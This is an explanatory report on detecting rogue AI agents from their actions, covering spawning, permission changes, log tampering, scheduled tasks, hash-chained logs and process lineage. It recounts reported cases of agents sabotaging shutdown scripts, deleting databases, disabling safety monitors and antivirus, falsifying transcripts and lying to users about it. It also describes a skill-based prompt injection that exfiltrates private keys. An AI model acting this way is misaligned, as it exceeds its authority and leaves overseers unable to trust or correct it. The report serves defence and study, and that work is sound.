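# Detecting Rogue AI Agents from Their Actions: Spawning, Self-Modification, Log Tampering and Scheduled Tasks

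## What is a rogue agent, and why judge it by its actions?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over many steps. It can edit files, run commands, query databases and send messages, often with nobody watching each step. A rogue agent is one that acts outside what its operator authorised. This definition doesn't depend on intent, because an operator can rarely tell, while an agent is still running, whether it has a hidden aim, has made a mistake or is following an attacker's instructions. It is easier to establish what the agent did, because commands, file changes and network connections leave traces. This report focuses mainly on four kinds of action: starting other agents or processes, changing the agent's own code or permissions, tampering with logs, and creating scheduled tasks.

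### From a model's text to a change on a computer

A developer might ask an agent to fix a program that miscalculates dates in leap years, then run the tests. The language model at the centre of the agent only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. The software around it, called the harness, passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. The harness begins by sending the model the developer's request, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each available tool.

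Instead of an answer, the model can produce a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here, the first call is to read the file that holds the date function. The harness checks the call against whatever limits it has, opens the file and adds the contents to the text that the model receives on the next turn. The model then produces a call that replaces three lines, followed by a call that runs the tests. To run them, the harness starts a command shell, which starts a test program, which opens files and may connect to a database. Each of these steps involves requests to the operating system, known as system calls. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call.

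The same action can appear in two records, as a tool call in the harness and as system calls in the operating system (a single tool call may set off thousands). Both records are useful only while the agent cannot alter them.

Even small working systems have these parts. Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents* describes a personal health-data assistant that consists of Anthropic's Claude model, a Microsoft framework that runs the tool loop, and twelve tools. Velida notes that the assistant could go wrong without an attacker tampering with its inputs if a model update changes which tools it picks, a framework bug produces calls in an odd order, or a deployment accidentally alters the system prompt. The assistant would still answer questions and call tools, so a check that it is "working" would miss the problem.

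### One action, several possible causes

The developer asked the agent only to fix a date function. Suppose the leap-year tests fail because the agent lacks permission to write to a certain folder, and the next entry in the record is an edit to the harness's settings that grants this permission. The edit is outside the authorised task, so the agent is rogue, regardless of why it made the edit.

One reason an agent may go rogue is that its model is misaligned, meaning that training has left it with aims its operator does not share. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes laboratory tests of such behavior. In one, Claude 3 Opus overwrote a new system prompt so that its existing goals stayed in force.

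An agent can pursue its task over-eagerly without any such aim. *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, from the security company Zenity, collects cases that involved no attacker. One agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS while trying to resolve a credentials mismatch during routine work, and another deleted a security researcher's mailbox although she had told it to confirm first. Zenity hypothesizes that because training rewards models for completing tasks, they treat a missing key or a refusal as one more obstacle to work around. It does not claim to know this, because confirming it would require the full trajectory, which is the harness's step-by-step record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. This category also includes plain mistakes, such as editing the wrong settings file.

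The remaining possibility is hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read (called prompt injection) and the agent follows them. SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM* describes a hypothetical coding agent that reads a web page containing such instructions, starts sending out internal files, and continues after the page is gone.

Trend Micro, another security company, was already distinguishing between accidental, subverted and malicious rogue AI in 2024. People build the malicious type to carry out attacks. A definition based on the operator's authorisation excludes most of these agents, because an agent built to attack is doing what its operator approved.

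Even controlled experiments can leave the cause of an agent's behaviour unclear. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a task and then tried to interrupt it with a shutdown script. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials, and they class this as self-preservation. But the models were in the middle of a task, and clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, though some models still did it. These results fit over-eagerness to finish the task about as well. The cause matters much more for choosing a repair, such as retraining, better instructions or closing a security hole, than for deciding whether to stop the agent.

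### Can an agent go rogue while doing its job?

Some people would reserve the word "rogue" for an agent that abandons its task. The debate became public after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Rebholz's *Rogue Agents* sets out two opposing comments that researchers gave to *Scientific American*. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, held that the agent had not gone rogue: it was doing what people asked of it and found a way out by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, called it "definitely rogue" because an instruction to solve a task had led to something nobody intended.

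Woodward's usage has some merit. "Rogue" suggests a rebellion, and if the goal never changed, the word can draw attention away from the people who set that goal and built the enclosure. Hobbhahn argues that assigning a goal does not mean approving every means of reaching it. Rebholz, whose company sells agent monitoring, thinks the disagreement is semantic and concludes that the agent went rogue while on mission. He rates four stages of the attack by mission, method, motive and magnitude. He rates every stage "on-mission", but his rating of the method goes from "debatable" to "excessive".

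That rating is persuasive about the agent's method but less so about its motive, which he grades from "good" to "suspicious" as the attack proceeds. His account shows that the agent's conduct changed between stages, but not that its motive did. If "rogue" means acting without authorisation, Hobbhahn is right to use the word, and Woodward's description can also stand. The agent may well have been pursuing its assigned goal, but it had no authority to enter another company's servers.

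### Two published lists of warning signs

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its rankings of software security risks, takes a similar view. Its list of the ten most critical risks in agentic applications, published on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), ends with "Rogue Agents" (ASI10). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, summarises this risk as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Several other entries cover ways an agent can be compromised, such as hijacked goals (ASI01) and poisoned memory (ASI06), while ASI10 covers what the agent does afterwards. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that an intrusion may start the divergence, but that the agent's later conduct is what makes it rogue. If a planted instruction turns the leap-year agent rogue, planting the instruction falls under ASI01, and the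 agent's subsequent copying of files falls under ASI10.

PointGuard AI lists several patterns under the entry, namely goal drift and scheming, workflow hijacking, collusion and self-replication, and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure). SC Media highlights OWASP's warning that a rogue agent's individual actions may look legitimate. Snyk's training lesson *Rogue agents* makes the same point about rules that validate each action in isolation. Velida counts seven guidelines for countermeasures in the entry and quotes several, including signed logs that nobody can rewrite, restricted environments for running agents, monitoring for abnormal actions, and kill switches.

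The Institute for Security and Technology's report borrows its method from Cold War intelligence work, where analysts decided in advance which developments would point to an attack. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven warning signs of a loss of control over AI:

- scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals behind an appearance of alignment;
- manipulation of users, operators or other AI systems;
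- deception, the systematic creation of false beliefs;
- self-preservation against shutdown, correction or replacement;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources such as network access, permissions or data;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to succeed in training;
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during deployment.

They use "indicator" for a behaviour to watch for and "indication" for a documented case of it. This report uses "indicator" more narrowly, to mean an observable action that a defender treats as evidence, but not proof, that an agent is rogue.

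The two lists overlap on scheming, drift and the misuse of access, but they differ in how they help someone reading a log. ASI10's test is whether an agent has left its function and scope, which the reader can check if the scope is written down. Most of the Institute's signs describe a purpose or a disposition. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the sign that translates most directly into log entries, and the Institute lists unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections and attempts to send data out as examples.

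Both works cite a case that shows the difference. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, against repeated instructions. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify this behavior as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Their scale of warning levels, from 0 to 5, puts an isolated production incident at level 2 but lists three signs in a single case as one mark of level 4. All three labels depend on the inference that the agent made the records to hide its error. It could have left the same records by filling an empty table with plausible rows to get a check to pass, but the deletion breached the freeze under either explanation.

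### Why not look inside the model?

If purpose separates these readings, a defender might look for it in the model's internal states. Zenity's researchers tried this in three ways. They first compared the internal activity of a normal model with that of a model deliberately trained to misbehave. The difference separated the two models perfectly on the data it came from, but it had captured which model was running, so it raised no alarm when the normal model itself behaved badly.

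They then stopped a normal model partway through a harmful answer and trained a classifier to predict whether it would continue or correct itself. Always guessing "correct itself" would have been right about 76% of the time, and the best classifier improved on that by only about 5 percentage points. When they trained it on one subject area (medical, legal or security advice) and tested it on another, it gave no benefit in five of six pairings. In the last experiment, strengthening an internal pattern associated with desperation raised a model's rate of blackmail from about 5% to about 20%, but a random change of the same size raised it to about 17%.

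Zenity concludes that a detector can warn before an agent acts, but only on data close to the detector's training data. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells monitoring fitted to each customer's agents, but the experiments do support the narrower claim that such detectors transfer badly. The model's written reasoning is not a safe substitute either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models did not always disclose the reasoning behind their answers. A monitor can establish that a file changed without interpreting the model's reasoning.

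### What makes an action a useful indicator

A good indicator has to be observable and rare in authorised work, and it should be hard for an agent escaping control to avoid. If a rule fires during every ordinary repair, defenders will miss the true alarms among the false ones, and if agents can easily avoid triggering it, it will catch only the clumsy ones. Deleting a file is observable but too common in authorised work. A false statement in a progress report may be serious, but defenders can't detect it from system records alone. Disabling a shutdown script is a better indicator because it leaves a changed file and a date repair never requires it, although an agent might avoid shutdown in some other way.

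Vendors' descriptions of rogue agents support the four indicators. SecureFlag describes an automation agent that creates replicas of itself across a network, and PointGuard AI's *Rogue Agent* lists agents that edit their own prompts, memory or configuration. The innocent causes in the table are based on what to expect in everyday computing, not on a count.

| Indicator | What it would gain a rogue agent | Commonest innocent cause |
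|---|---|---|
| Starting other agents or processes | Work that continues after the operator stops the original agent | A test or build program starts its usual helper programs |
| Changing its own code or permissions | Access that the operator withheld, or the removal of a restriction | The task needs a setting or folder that nobody thought to allow |
| Tampering with logs | Less evidence of what it did earlier | Routine clearing of old logs to free disk space |
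| Creating scheduled tasks | A way to run again after its session has ended | A user wants a nightly backup or report |

None of the four actions passes every test in every setting. Programs start processes so often that doing so is very weak evidence that an agent is rogue, but starting a second agent is stronger evidence. Creating a scheduled task would be odd for an agent asked to fix a leap-year bug, but an agent asked to set up backups has permission to do so because that is its whole job.

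### The written list of permissions

A defender therefore needs a written list of what the agent may do before writing any alarm rules. Velida's health assistant is an easy case because all twelve of its tools only read data. It has no tools for writing data, running code, browsing the web or creating agents. If it changed a record, that would be unauthorized whatever its motive.

It is harder to specify what a coding agent may do, because it usually has a command shell, which can do nearly anything the machine allows. A list of tools is not enough, so the specification also has to cover folders, commands, network addresses and what may keep running after the session. SecureFlag recommends a signed statement of allowed tools, goals and data, which the system enforces before each action. Snyk also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it should be doing. In its fictional example, an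 indexing agent can access a company's whole document store, but its job covers only the approved collections. Its access rights would let it open any document, so the system would need to check the written list to stop it at the first one outside those collections. Snyk acknowledges that most teams have never written such a specification for any system.

For the leap-year repair, the list could be short. The agent may edit files in the project folder and run the test program and any process that program normally starts. It may not start other agents, change the harness's settings, edit or delete logs, or create scheduled tasks. The settings edit that gave it access to the extra folder is therefore a breach. Even if the repair needed that access, the agent should have asked for it. The list will still have gaps. For example, the tests may require a software package whose installer schedules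 a weekly update. By installing it, the agent creates a scheduled task that the developer didn't foresee but wouldn't mind, and a person has to decide whether to add it to the list.

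## Can the record of an agent's actions be trusted?

A written list of permissions helps a defender only if there is also a record of what the agent did. If the leap-year agent isn't allowed to change the harness's settings, the defender needs a log that would show it doing so. The trajectory and the operating system's record of system calls and network traffic contain different information, and a rogue agent may be able to alter either one.

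### What each record covers

The trajectory is the easier of the two to read because it includes the model's reasoning, so a reviewer can see what the agent was apparently trying to do when it opened a file. Recording it also adds little overhead, because the harness has to keep most of this text for the model's next turn anyway.

The main weakness of an agent's trajectory, the record of its tool calls and their output, is that it does not show what happens while a tool runs. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that when an agent runs a script, the trajectory contains the command that started the script and any text the script printed, but not the files the script opened, the programs it started or the hosts it contacted.

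They also argue that a trajectory holds only what the agent reports about itself, so it is evidence only as far as the agent cooperates. This seems too strong when the harness runs out of the agent's reach, because ordinary software writes the entries and the model cannot choose to leave one out. But a coding agent on a developer's laptop typically has the developer's access rights, so it may be able to change the files where the harness stores the trajectory. The model's written reasoning is self-report in either case, and some providers return it only in encrypted form, so a reviewer can read only the actions.

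A log of system calls covers what a script does as well as what the agent does directly. AgentSpy, a system built by Bühler and colleagues, keeps such a log for agents that it runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). It installs whatever the task requires, starts recording, runs the agent, stops recording and then copies the logs out, so the agent's record includes neither the installation nor the copying.

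Linux's built-in audit service logs the system calls made by the agent and all its descendant processes. Each entry gives the time, the process, the call, the file or host involved and the result. A separate program logs network traffic, which lets AgentSpy match IP addresses to host names. The recorder skips very frequent calls that name no file, program or host, such as requests for memory.

For security checks, AgentSpy uses a different recorder that compares system calls with fixed rules. The rules flag an agent that reads passwords or private keys, changes files outside its working folder, runs programs from untrusted locations, gains privileges, or contacts a host not on the task's list. Bühler and colleagues timed 12 combinations of model and task, ten times with recording and ten without, and found no significant slowdown from either form of recording, although with so few runs they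 could have detected only a large one.

### One script run, seen from both places

The AgentSpy paper describes an example in which the two records differ. An agent has to list the invented references in a bibliography that also contains real ones. It has a "skill", a folder of instructions and helper scripts for this kind of work. An attacker has added one instruction to the skill, telling the agent to run a certain script before it reports, supposedly to refresh stored data. The script sends the user's private keys, which can be used to log in to other machines, to an outside host. The script then runs the validation that the task requires, so the result looks normal.

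| What happened | Trajectory | System calls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the script | One tool call, which finished successfully | A shell started the script |
| The script opened a private key | No entry | A file-transfer program opened the key file |
| The script contacted an outside host | No entry | The same program connected to that host |

Two of AgentSpy's rules raise an alarm here, one because a program opened a private key and the other because the host is not on the task's list. Nobody tampered with the trajectory, and its entry is accurate. A reviewer who read only that entry would have no reason to object.

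The same gap appears in harmless runs. In one run of the reference-checking task, the agent wrote a short piece of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of scholarly publications. The trajectory records this as a single action, but the system calls show 35 connections to Crossref. In the same run, the agent tried a script that searches Google Scholar, which failed because a software package was missing. Here the system calls are evidence in the agent's favour, since they show that the script contacted no host and opened none of the task's files.

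### What system calls leave out

A system-call record can show that a program opened a key file and then connected to a host, but not what the program sent, because most network traffic is encrypted. An agent that logs in to a server with its owner's approval produces the same two entries. Telling approved connections from unapproved ones requires checking whether the host is on the task's list, so interpreting the record depends on a written specification as much as any alarm rule does.

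Actions inside an online service are even harder to see from the operating system. Whether an agent reads one email or deletes a whole mailbox, the operating system may record only a connection to the mail provider. The trajectory is the better record here, because it contains the request to delete.

Fixed rules can also miss a harmful change that stays within permitted limits. Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on five attacks, each of a different kind. The only one it missed in every successful run was a backdoor. The script in that attack added an outside address to the project's settings so that the agent could later send code there. It made the change inside the permitted folder and caused no network traffic, so no rule matched. AgentSpy would have raised an alarm only when the agent used the address. The researchers note that catching the change itself would require a custom rule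 for tasks that have no reason to add such an address.

AgentSpy also assumes that the operating system and the harness can be trusted. It records inside the same virtual machine as the agent and copies the logs out at the end. This is reasonable for testing a suspicious skill, but a defender watching a live agent would do better to send each entry to another machine as it is recorded. Otherwise, an agent that gained administrator rights could alter the system-call record too.

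### A firewall alarm during training at Alibaba

A record that the agent cannot reach may also be the first to show that something is wrong. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an agent model called ROME, reports an example from real operations. The developers were using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Something on those servers was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

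The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system logs and the records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the model's logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic. In one case it opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. In others it used the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. These actions were neither requested in the tasks nor needed to complete them.

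Unlike in the AgentSpy example, the agent's own logs contained the relevant steps, but the team had no reason to look at those steps among a great many others until the firewall raised alerts. The alerts alone would not have been enough, because they were equally consistent with an outside attacker before the team matched them to the agent's tool calls.

The match in time is good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but weaker evidence for the paper's explanation that the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning. For detection, that explanation matters less than the firewall's location outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the agent.

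### Four kinds of log tampering

ROME's logs were intact when the team read them, but a defender cannot count on that because an agent may interfere with the records. The interference can itself be a sign of a rogue agent. It takes four main forms, and each looks different to an observer whose records the agent cannot change.

| Form of tampering | What an outside observer sees | Common innocent cause |
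|---|---|---|
| Switching logging off | A change to the logging service's settings or running state, followed by silence | A developer turns logging down while debugging |
| Deleting entries | A gap in the sequence numbers | Log rotation moves old entries to an archive |
| Writing false entries | Two records that disagree | The clocks on two machines are out of step |
| Disabling security software | A missed periodic signal | An update restarts the software |

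A periodic signal is a short message that a program sends to another machine at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. If an antivirus program sends one every minute, the receiving machine might raise an alarm after three minutes of silence. Waiting for three missed messages reduces false alarms, since a network fault could cause a single miss, but it also gives an agent that shuts down the program up to three minutes before anyone is alerted.

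### Alerts that nobody received

OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which its agents weakened a monitor that checks other agents' work for misaligned behaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates them to 3 and 6 October. Both began as routine engineering jobs.

The first case is described by Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

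A researcher asked an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there while it searched. When the monitor stalled, the agent decided that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the second to turn the alerts off, which it did. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

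A periodic signal from the monitor would not have exposed this failure, because the monitor was still running. The failure was between the monitor and the people it was supposed to warn. A defender could catch this kind of failure by regularly feeding the monitor a harmless test case and checking that the resulting alert reaches someone.

In the other case, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy some code from a reference version without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When it handed the job to a subordinate agent, it loosened this requirement to "as appropriate" for the reference code, and both agents then treated that as permission to leave the monitor out. The finished work had no monitor and replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked the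 agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

Here the agent's report was false, and the project's own tests would have appeared to confirm it. The user needed evidence the agent had not edited, such as a list of running programs to compare with a list of those sending data to the monitor. The same comparison would help with several other cases OpenAI reported, in which agents launched new deployments with monitoring turned off. Zorz notes that the agents were still monitored, but the software they launched was not. A monitor that never started sends no signal, so people notice its absence only if they know it should be running.

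OpenAI gave neither episode its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and no automatic control stopped either run. The company has since given its automated reviewer specific instructions to block attempts to disable the monitor. It does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour, and plans to test whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. Whatever the tests find, the Astra agent's instructions ruled out what it did.

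### Security software as an obstacle

An agent may also disable security software simply because the software blocks its task. In *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the AI security company Irregular describes building a simulated corporate network and putting an agent in charge of a backup server, where it fetched files on request. One requested file contained malware, and the server's endpoint protection (antivirus software that guards a single machine) blocked the download. The agent could have reported the failure, but it obtained administrator rights that nobody had given it, disabled the protection and completed the download.

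None of the agent's instructions mentioned security or hacking, but they did include the kind of encouragement developers often use to get agents to finish their work. Irregular thinks this made the agent more likely to treat a security control as a problem to solve. Irregular's tests used publicly available models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*.

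Irregular says that such behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs" across its three scenarios, which is too vague to serve as a rate. The company also has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, the test shows that an agent can behave this way without an attacker writing its instructions. It also shows why this indicator is fairly strong on a backup server. Fetching a file never requires disabling antivirus software, and if the software reports to another machine, the missing reports are visible there even when the agent controls the server completely.

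### Deleted entries and hash chains

Deleted entries are harder to spot than a log that stops, because new entries keep appearing after the deletion. The simplest defence is to number the entries. If a log runs 41, 42, 44, something has removed entry 43 or stopped it from arriving, though the gap doesn't show why. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) covers an investigation of OpenAI agents that accessed Australian government websites and tried to erase traces of their activity. The security company Asymmetric Security could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

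Sequence numbers fail if the agent can edit the log, because it can renumber the remaining entries. A hash chain makes such editing much harder to hide. It relies on a hash function, written H, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, any change to the text gives a different one for all practical purposes, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts with the same code. Each entry in the chain gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash before it:

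$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the i-th entry, $h_i$ is its hash, and $h_0$ is an agreed starting value. Suppose the log of the leap-year repair has three entries. The four-character hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| i | Entry $e_i$ | Hash $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01, the agent opens the date file | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02, the agent changes the harness's settings | b240 |
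| 3 | 10:03, the agent runs the tests | 59fa |

Suppose the agent later alters entry 2 to record that it only read the settings. A checker who recomputes H(7c1e, altered entry 2) gets, say, e816 instead of b240, which reveals the alteration. If the agent instead removes entry 2, the checker computes the hash of entry 3 from 7c1e rather than b240, and the result doesn't match 59fa.

Checking the chain alone doesn't reveal entries deleted from the end. If the agent deletes entry 3 and its hash, the log ends at b240 and everything that remains is consistent. An agent that knows how the hashes are computed can also alter entry 2, then recalculate its hash and entry 3's, which again leaves a consistent chain. To detect either change, the checker needs a record of the original last hash, 59fa, kept somewhere the agent can't change it, such as another machine. In both cases the log would no longer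 end in that hash.

The copy protects only the entries that came before it. If the logging service sends out its latest hash every five minutes, an agent that controls the log can rewrite up to five minutes of entries without contradicting any copy. Sending each hash as soon as it is computed removes most of that delay. The service can also sign each entry with a secret key that the agent cannot obtain. This prevents the agent from producing valid replacements, but it could still delete entries from the end of the log.

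Hashing log entries does not ensure that they are accurate. If the agent controls the logging service at 10:02 and has it write the false entry "reads the settings" from the start, the hash chain will preserve that entry. Signatures have the same limitation. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a logging system with signed and hashed entries, and assumes that a malicious agent can send any content but cannot steal the signing keys. Under that assumption, a signature shows where an entry came from, but not whether it is accurate.

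A hash chain also can't detect that an event was never logged. The system in that paper tries to detect such omissions from the usual order of events. For example, an agent that handles orders normally starts up, validates an order, routes it and confirms it. A statistical model learns which log entries to expect at each stage, and the system raises an alarm when a sequence is too improbable. The developers trained the model on 8,000 normal sequences, averaging about five entries each.

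The threshold was set at the 5th percentile of the training sequences, so about one in twenty ordinary sequences would trigger an alarm if later work resembled the training data. The method also suits an agent that follows a fixed routine better than one that writes code. In AgentSpy's reference-checking example, the same agent and model solved the same task three times, using one file-transfer program 32 times in one run and never in the other two.

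### Transcripts with false entries

The clearest evidence that agents can falsify their own trajectories comes from an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 trajectories, which they call transcripts, from OpenAI agents linked to the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

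About 7% of the transcripts were false in places. At least 96 of them contained clear evidence that a recorded tool call or its output differed from what really happened. In one, the recorded command should have printed a particular word, but the transcript shows a different one. All the cases the investigators found were small tests like this and easy to recognise.

According to their written reasoning, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. In every case the investigators saw, the stated target was the scorer and not a human reader. Wijk and colleagues add in a footnote that, as far as they understand, OpenAI never implemented such a check. The agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read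 that too. This makes the stated motive more believable, since an agent hiding from people would have had good reason to hide its plans. Even so, a security team relying on the falsified transcripts would be misled.

The 7% figure does not show how often agents in general falsify records, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and most came from a search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board, where they were sharing ways to do this. Many of those agents also had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The figure may still be too low for these transcripts, because subtler falsification would be harder to find, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule it out. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and they could not be sure that those agents reported honestly.

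Before an agent could falsify later entries in its transcript, it had to take preparatory steps, which the transcript did record. Defenders may therefore be able to catch the preparation even if everything after it is unreliable. Some agents also tried to edit or delete logs stored in their own containers (the isolated environments where they ran commands), though they recognised that these were not the official copies. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier part of its official transcript, but they could not rule it out. Keeping the official copy outside the containers seems to have helped.

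The investigators also checked the transcripts against a second record, the message board itself. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because container resets had wiped recent activity from them without any agent intending it.

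### Telling tampering from maintenance

Container resets are one of many ordinary causes of damaged logs, and log rotation is probably the most common. In rotation, the system closes the current file at set times, moves it to an archive and eventually deletes it, so that the log doesn't grow forever. A checker that reads only the current file will find the earlier entries missing. But rotation runs on a schedule under the system's own account, and the archive should contain the missing entries with their hashes intact. A deletion is much more suspicious if it happens at an unscheduled time, was made by a process the agent started, and left no archived copy.

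A full disk stops the log entirely instead of leaving gaps in it. If a faulty test writes endless output, the disk fills up and the logging service can no longer save anything. Other programs on the same machine should fail to write at about the same time, and an outside record of disk space would show it running out beforehand. An agent may well have started the faulty test, so tracing the stopped log back to the agent does not establish whether the agent tampered with it.

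Debugging is the hardest case, because a person or agent changes the logging on purpose. Developers switch off a noisy log to find an error in it, or pause antivirus software to see whether it is slowing down a program. An agent repairing a logging service has to stop and restart it. These changes differ from tampering because they are permitted, and someone should have recorded the permission beforehand. The leap-year agent's case is simple because its list forbids editing or deleting logs. The OpenAI agents were working on systems that contained the monitor, so some changes near it were expected, and a rule that fired on every such change would have raised many false alarms. A narrower rule could fire only when the monitor stops covering something it covered before.

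Even with these innocent causes, a defender has reason to investigate a loss of logging quickly, because it may destroy the evidence that would explain it. Most other suspicious actions leave the rest of the record available to check later. A sensible response is to pause the agent and preserve the outside records while someone checks whether the disk is full.

An intact log is weaker evidence in an agent's favour than a damaged log is against it, because a rogue agent needs to tamper with a log only if the log would otherwise show what it did. In the AgentSpy example, the private keys left the machine without anyone altering a log, because the trajectory wasn't detailed enough to show it.

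## When does starting other agents or processes point to trouble?

An agent that leaves every log intact can still move work out of its operator's sight by spawning, which is what security writers call starting another program or agent. Spawning can be as ordinary as running a test or as serious as a model installing a copy of itself on a stranger's server, so an alarm on every instance would be useless. A defender needs to know what started and which record would show it.

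### Four things called spawning

A process is a running program, and a child process is one that another process started. The leap-year agent starts child processes whenever it runs the tests.

When an agent uses a sub-agent, the harness opens a second conversation with the model, gives it a narrower job (such as searching the code for other date functions) and passes the answer back to the first agent. The harness may do this without starting a new program, in which case the operating system shows only more traffic to the same model service.

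An agent with a command shell can also start an agent that the harness doesn't control. It might find an access key in a file, which is a secret code that identifies the account paying for a model, and use it to run a second agent program. In the most serious case, the agent runs a copy of the model on another machine, which requires the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and software to run them.

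| What starts | Main record | Normal for a coding agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Child process | The operating system's process tree | Yes, in almost every session |
| Sub-agent started through the harness | The harness's log | Yes, if the harness offers sub-agents |
| Agent outside the harness, with its own credentials | Use of an access key, a charge on the model-service bill, and sometimes a request to a cloud provider for a new machine | Rarely |
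| Copy of the model on another machine | A very large file transfer, a new model-serving program and heavy use of graphics processors | No |

Sub-agents alone are weak evidence that something is wrong. The OpenAI agents that weakened their monitor in October 2026 had sub-agents, but so do many agents doing routine engineering work. An agent running outside the harness is more suspicious, although a developer may ask for one, for example to compare two products. The developer may also lack the records that would reveal such an agent, because records of cloud requests and model bills often go to whoever manages the company's accounts.

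### Tracing a process to its parent

Process lineage means tracing each process to the one that started it, called its parent. The operating system gives every process a number and stores its parent's number alongside. Suppose a database helper is process 541. Its parent is the test program (530), whose parent is a shell (522), whose parent is the agent's harness (410). The helper therefore descends from the agent, even though it doesn't appear in any tool call.

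The chain can break on a single machine. If the test program ends before the helper does, Linux gives the helper a new parent, often process 1, the first one the system started. The process tree then no longer links the helper to the agent. Developers detach processes like this for good reasons, such as keeping a test database running between tests. A log preserves the link if it recorded each process's parent when the process started. Linux can also attach a group label to the agent's session, which its descendants inherit.

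Lineage doesn't extend to another machine. If the agent logs in to a second server and starts a program there, that program descends from the second server's login service. To connect the two process trees, a defender has to match the network connection, the time and the account.

According to the security company Elastic, the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped OpenAI's research environment, took over another company's code sandbox and launched the attack from there. Its first commands inside Hugging Face ran within a program that processes datasets, so they could appear under a legitimate service account. No process tree at Hugging Face led back to an OpenAI agent.

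Elastic's rules for this stage flag unusual pairs of parent and child processes, such as a dataset-processing program that starts a shell or a download tool. The company, which sells the product that runs these rules, advises customers not to trust a whole process tree just because an approved tool sits at the top. It prefers alerts on outcomes, such as reading credentials or contacting an unusual destination, and uses process ancestry mainly to reduce alerts from noisy rules. That seems right for coding agents, because the approved harness is the ancestor of both harmless and harmful processes.

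### A rule for model calls and new machines

A defender can combine lineage with the written list of permissions in one rule:

> Raise an alarm when a process descended from the agent calls a model service, or creates a machine, outside the permitted list.

This is a single-action rule, meaning that one action alone determines whether it raises an alarm. For model calls, the list should name the program, the service and the access key. A list of services alone would miss an unapproved agent that used the same service as the approved one.

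Suppose the developer now lets the leap-year agent start one sub-agent. The harness makes the sub-agent's model calls with the usual key, and all three details match the list, so there is no alarm.

A build script is a harder test for many rules because it may start hundreds of processes in a minute. It usually causes no trouble here, since compilers and test programs don't normally call language models or create machines. But if the software under repair has its own chatbot, its tests may call a model service, and a large test suite may rent cloud machines for an hour. Each would raise a false alarm until someone added it to the list.

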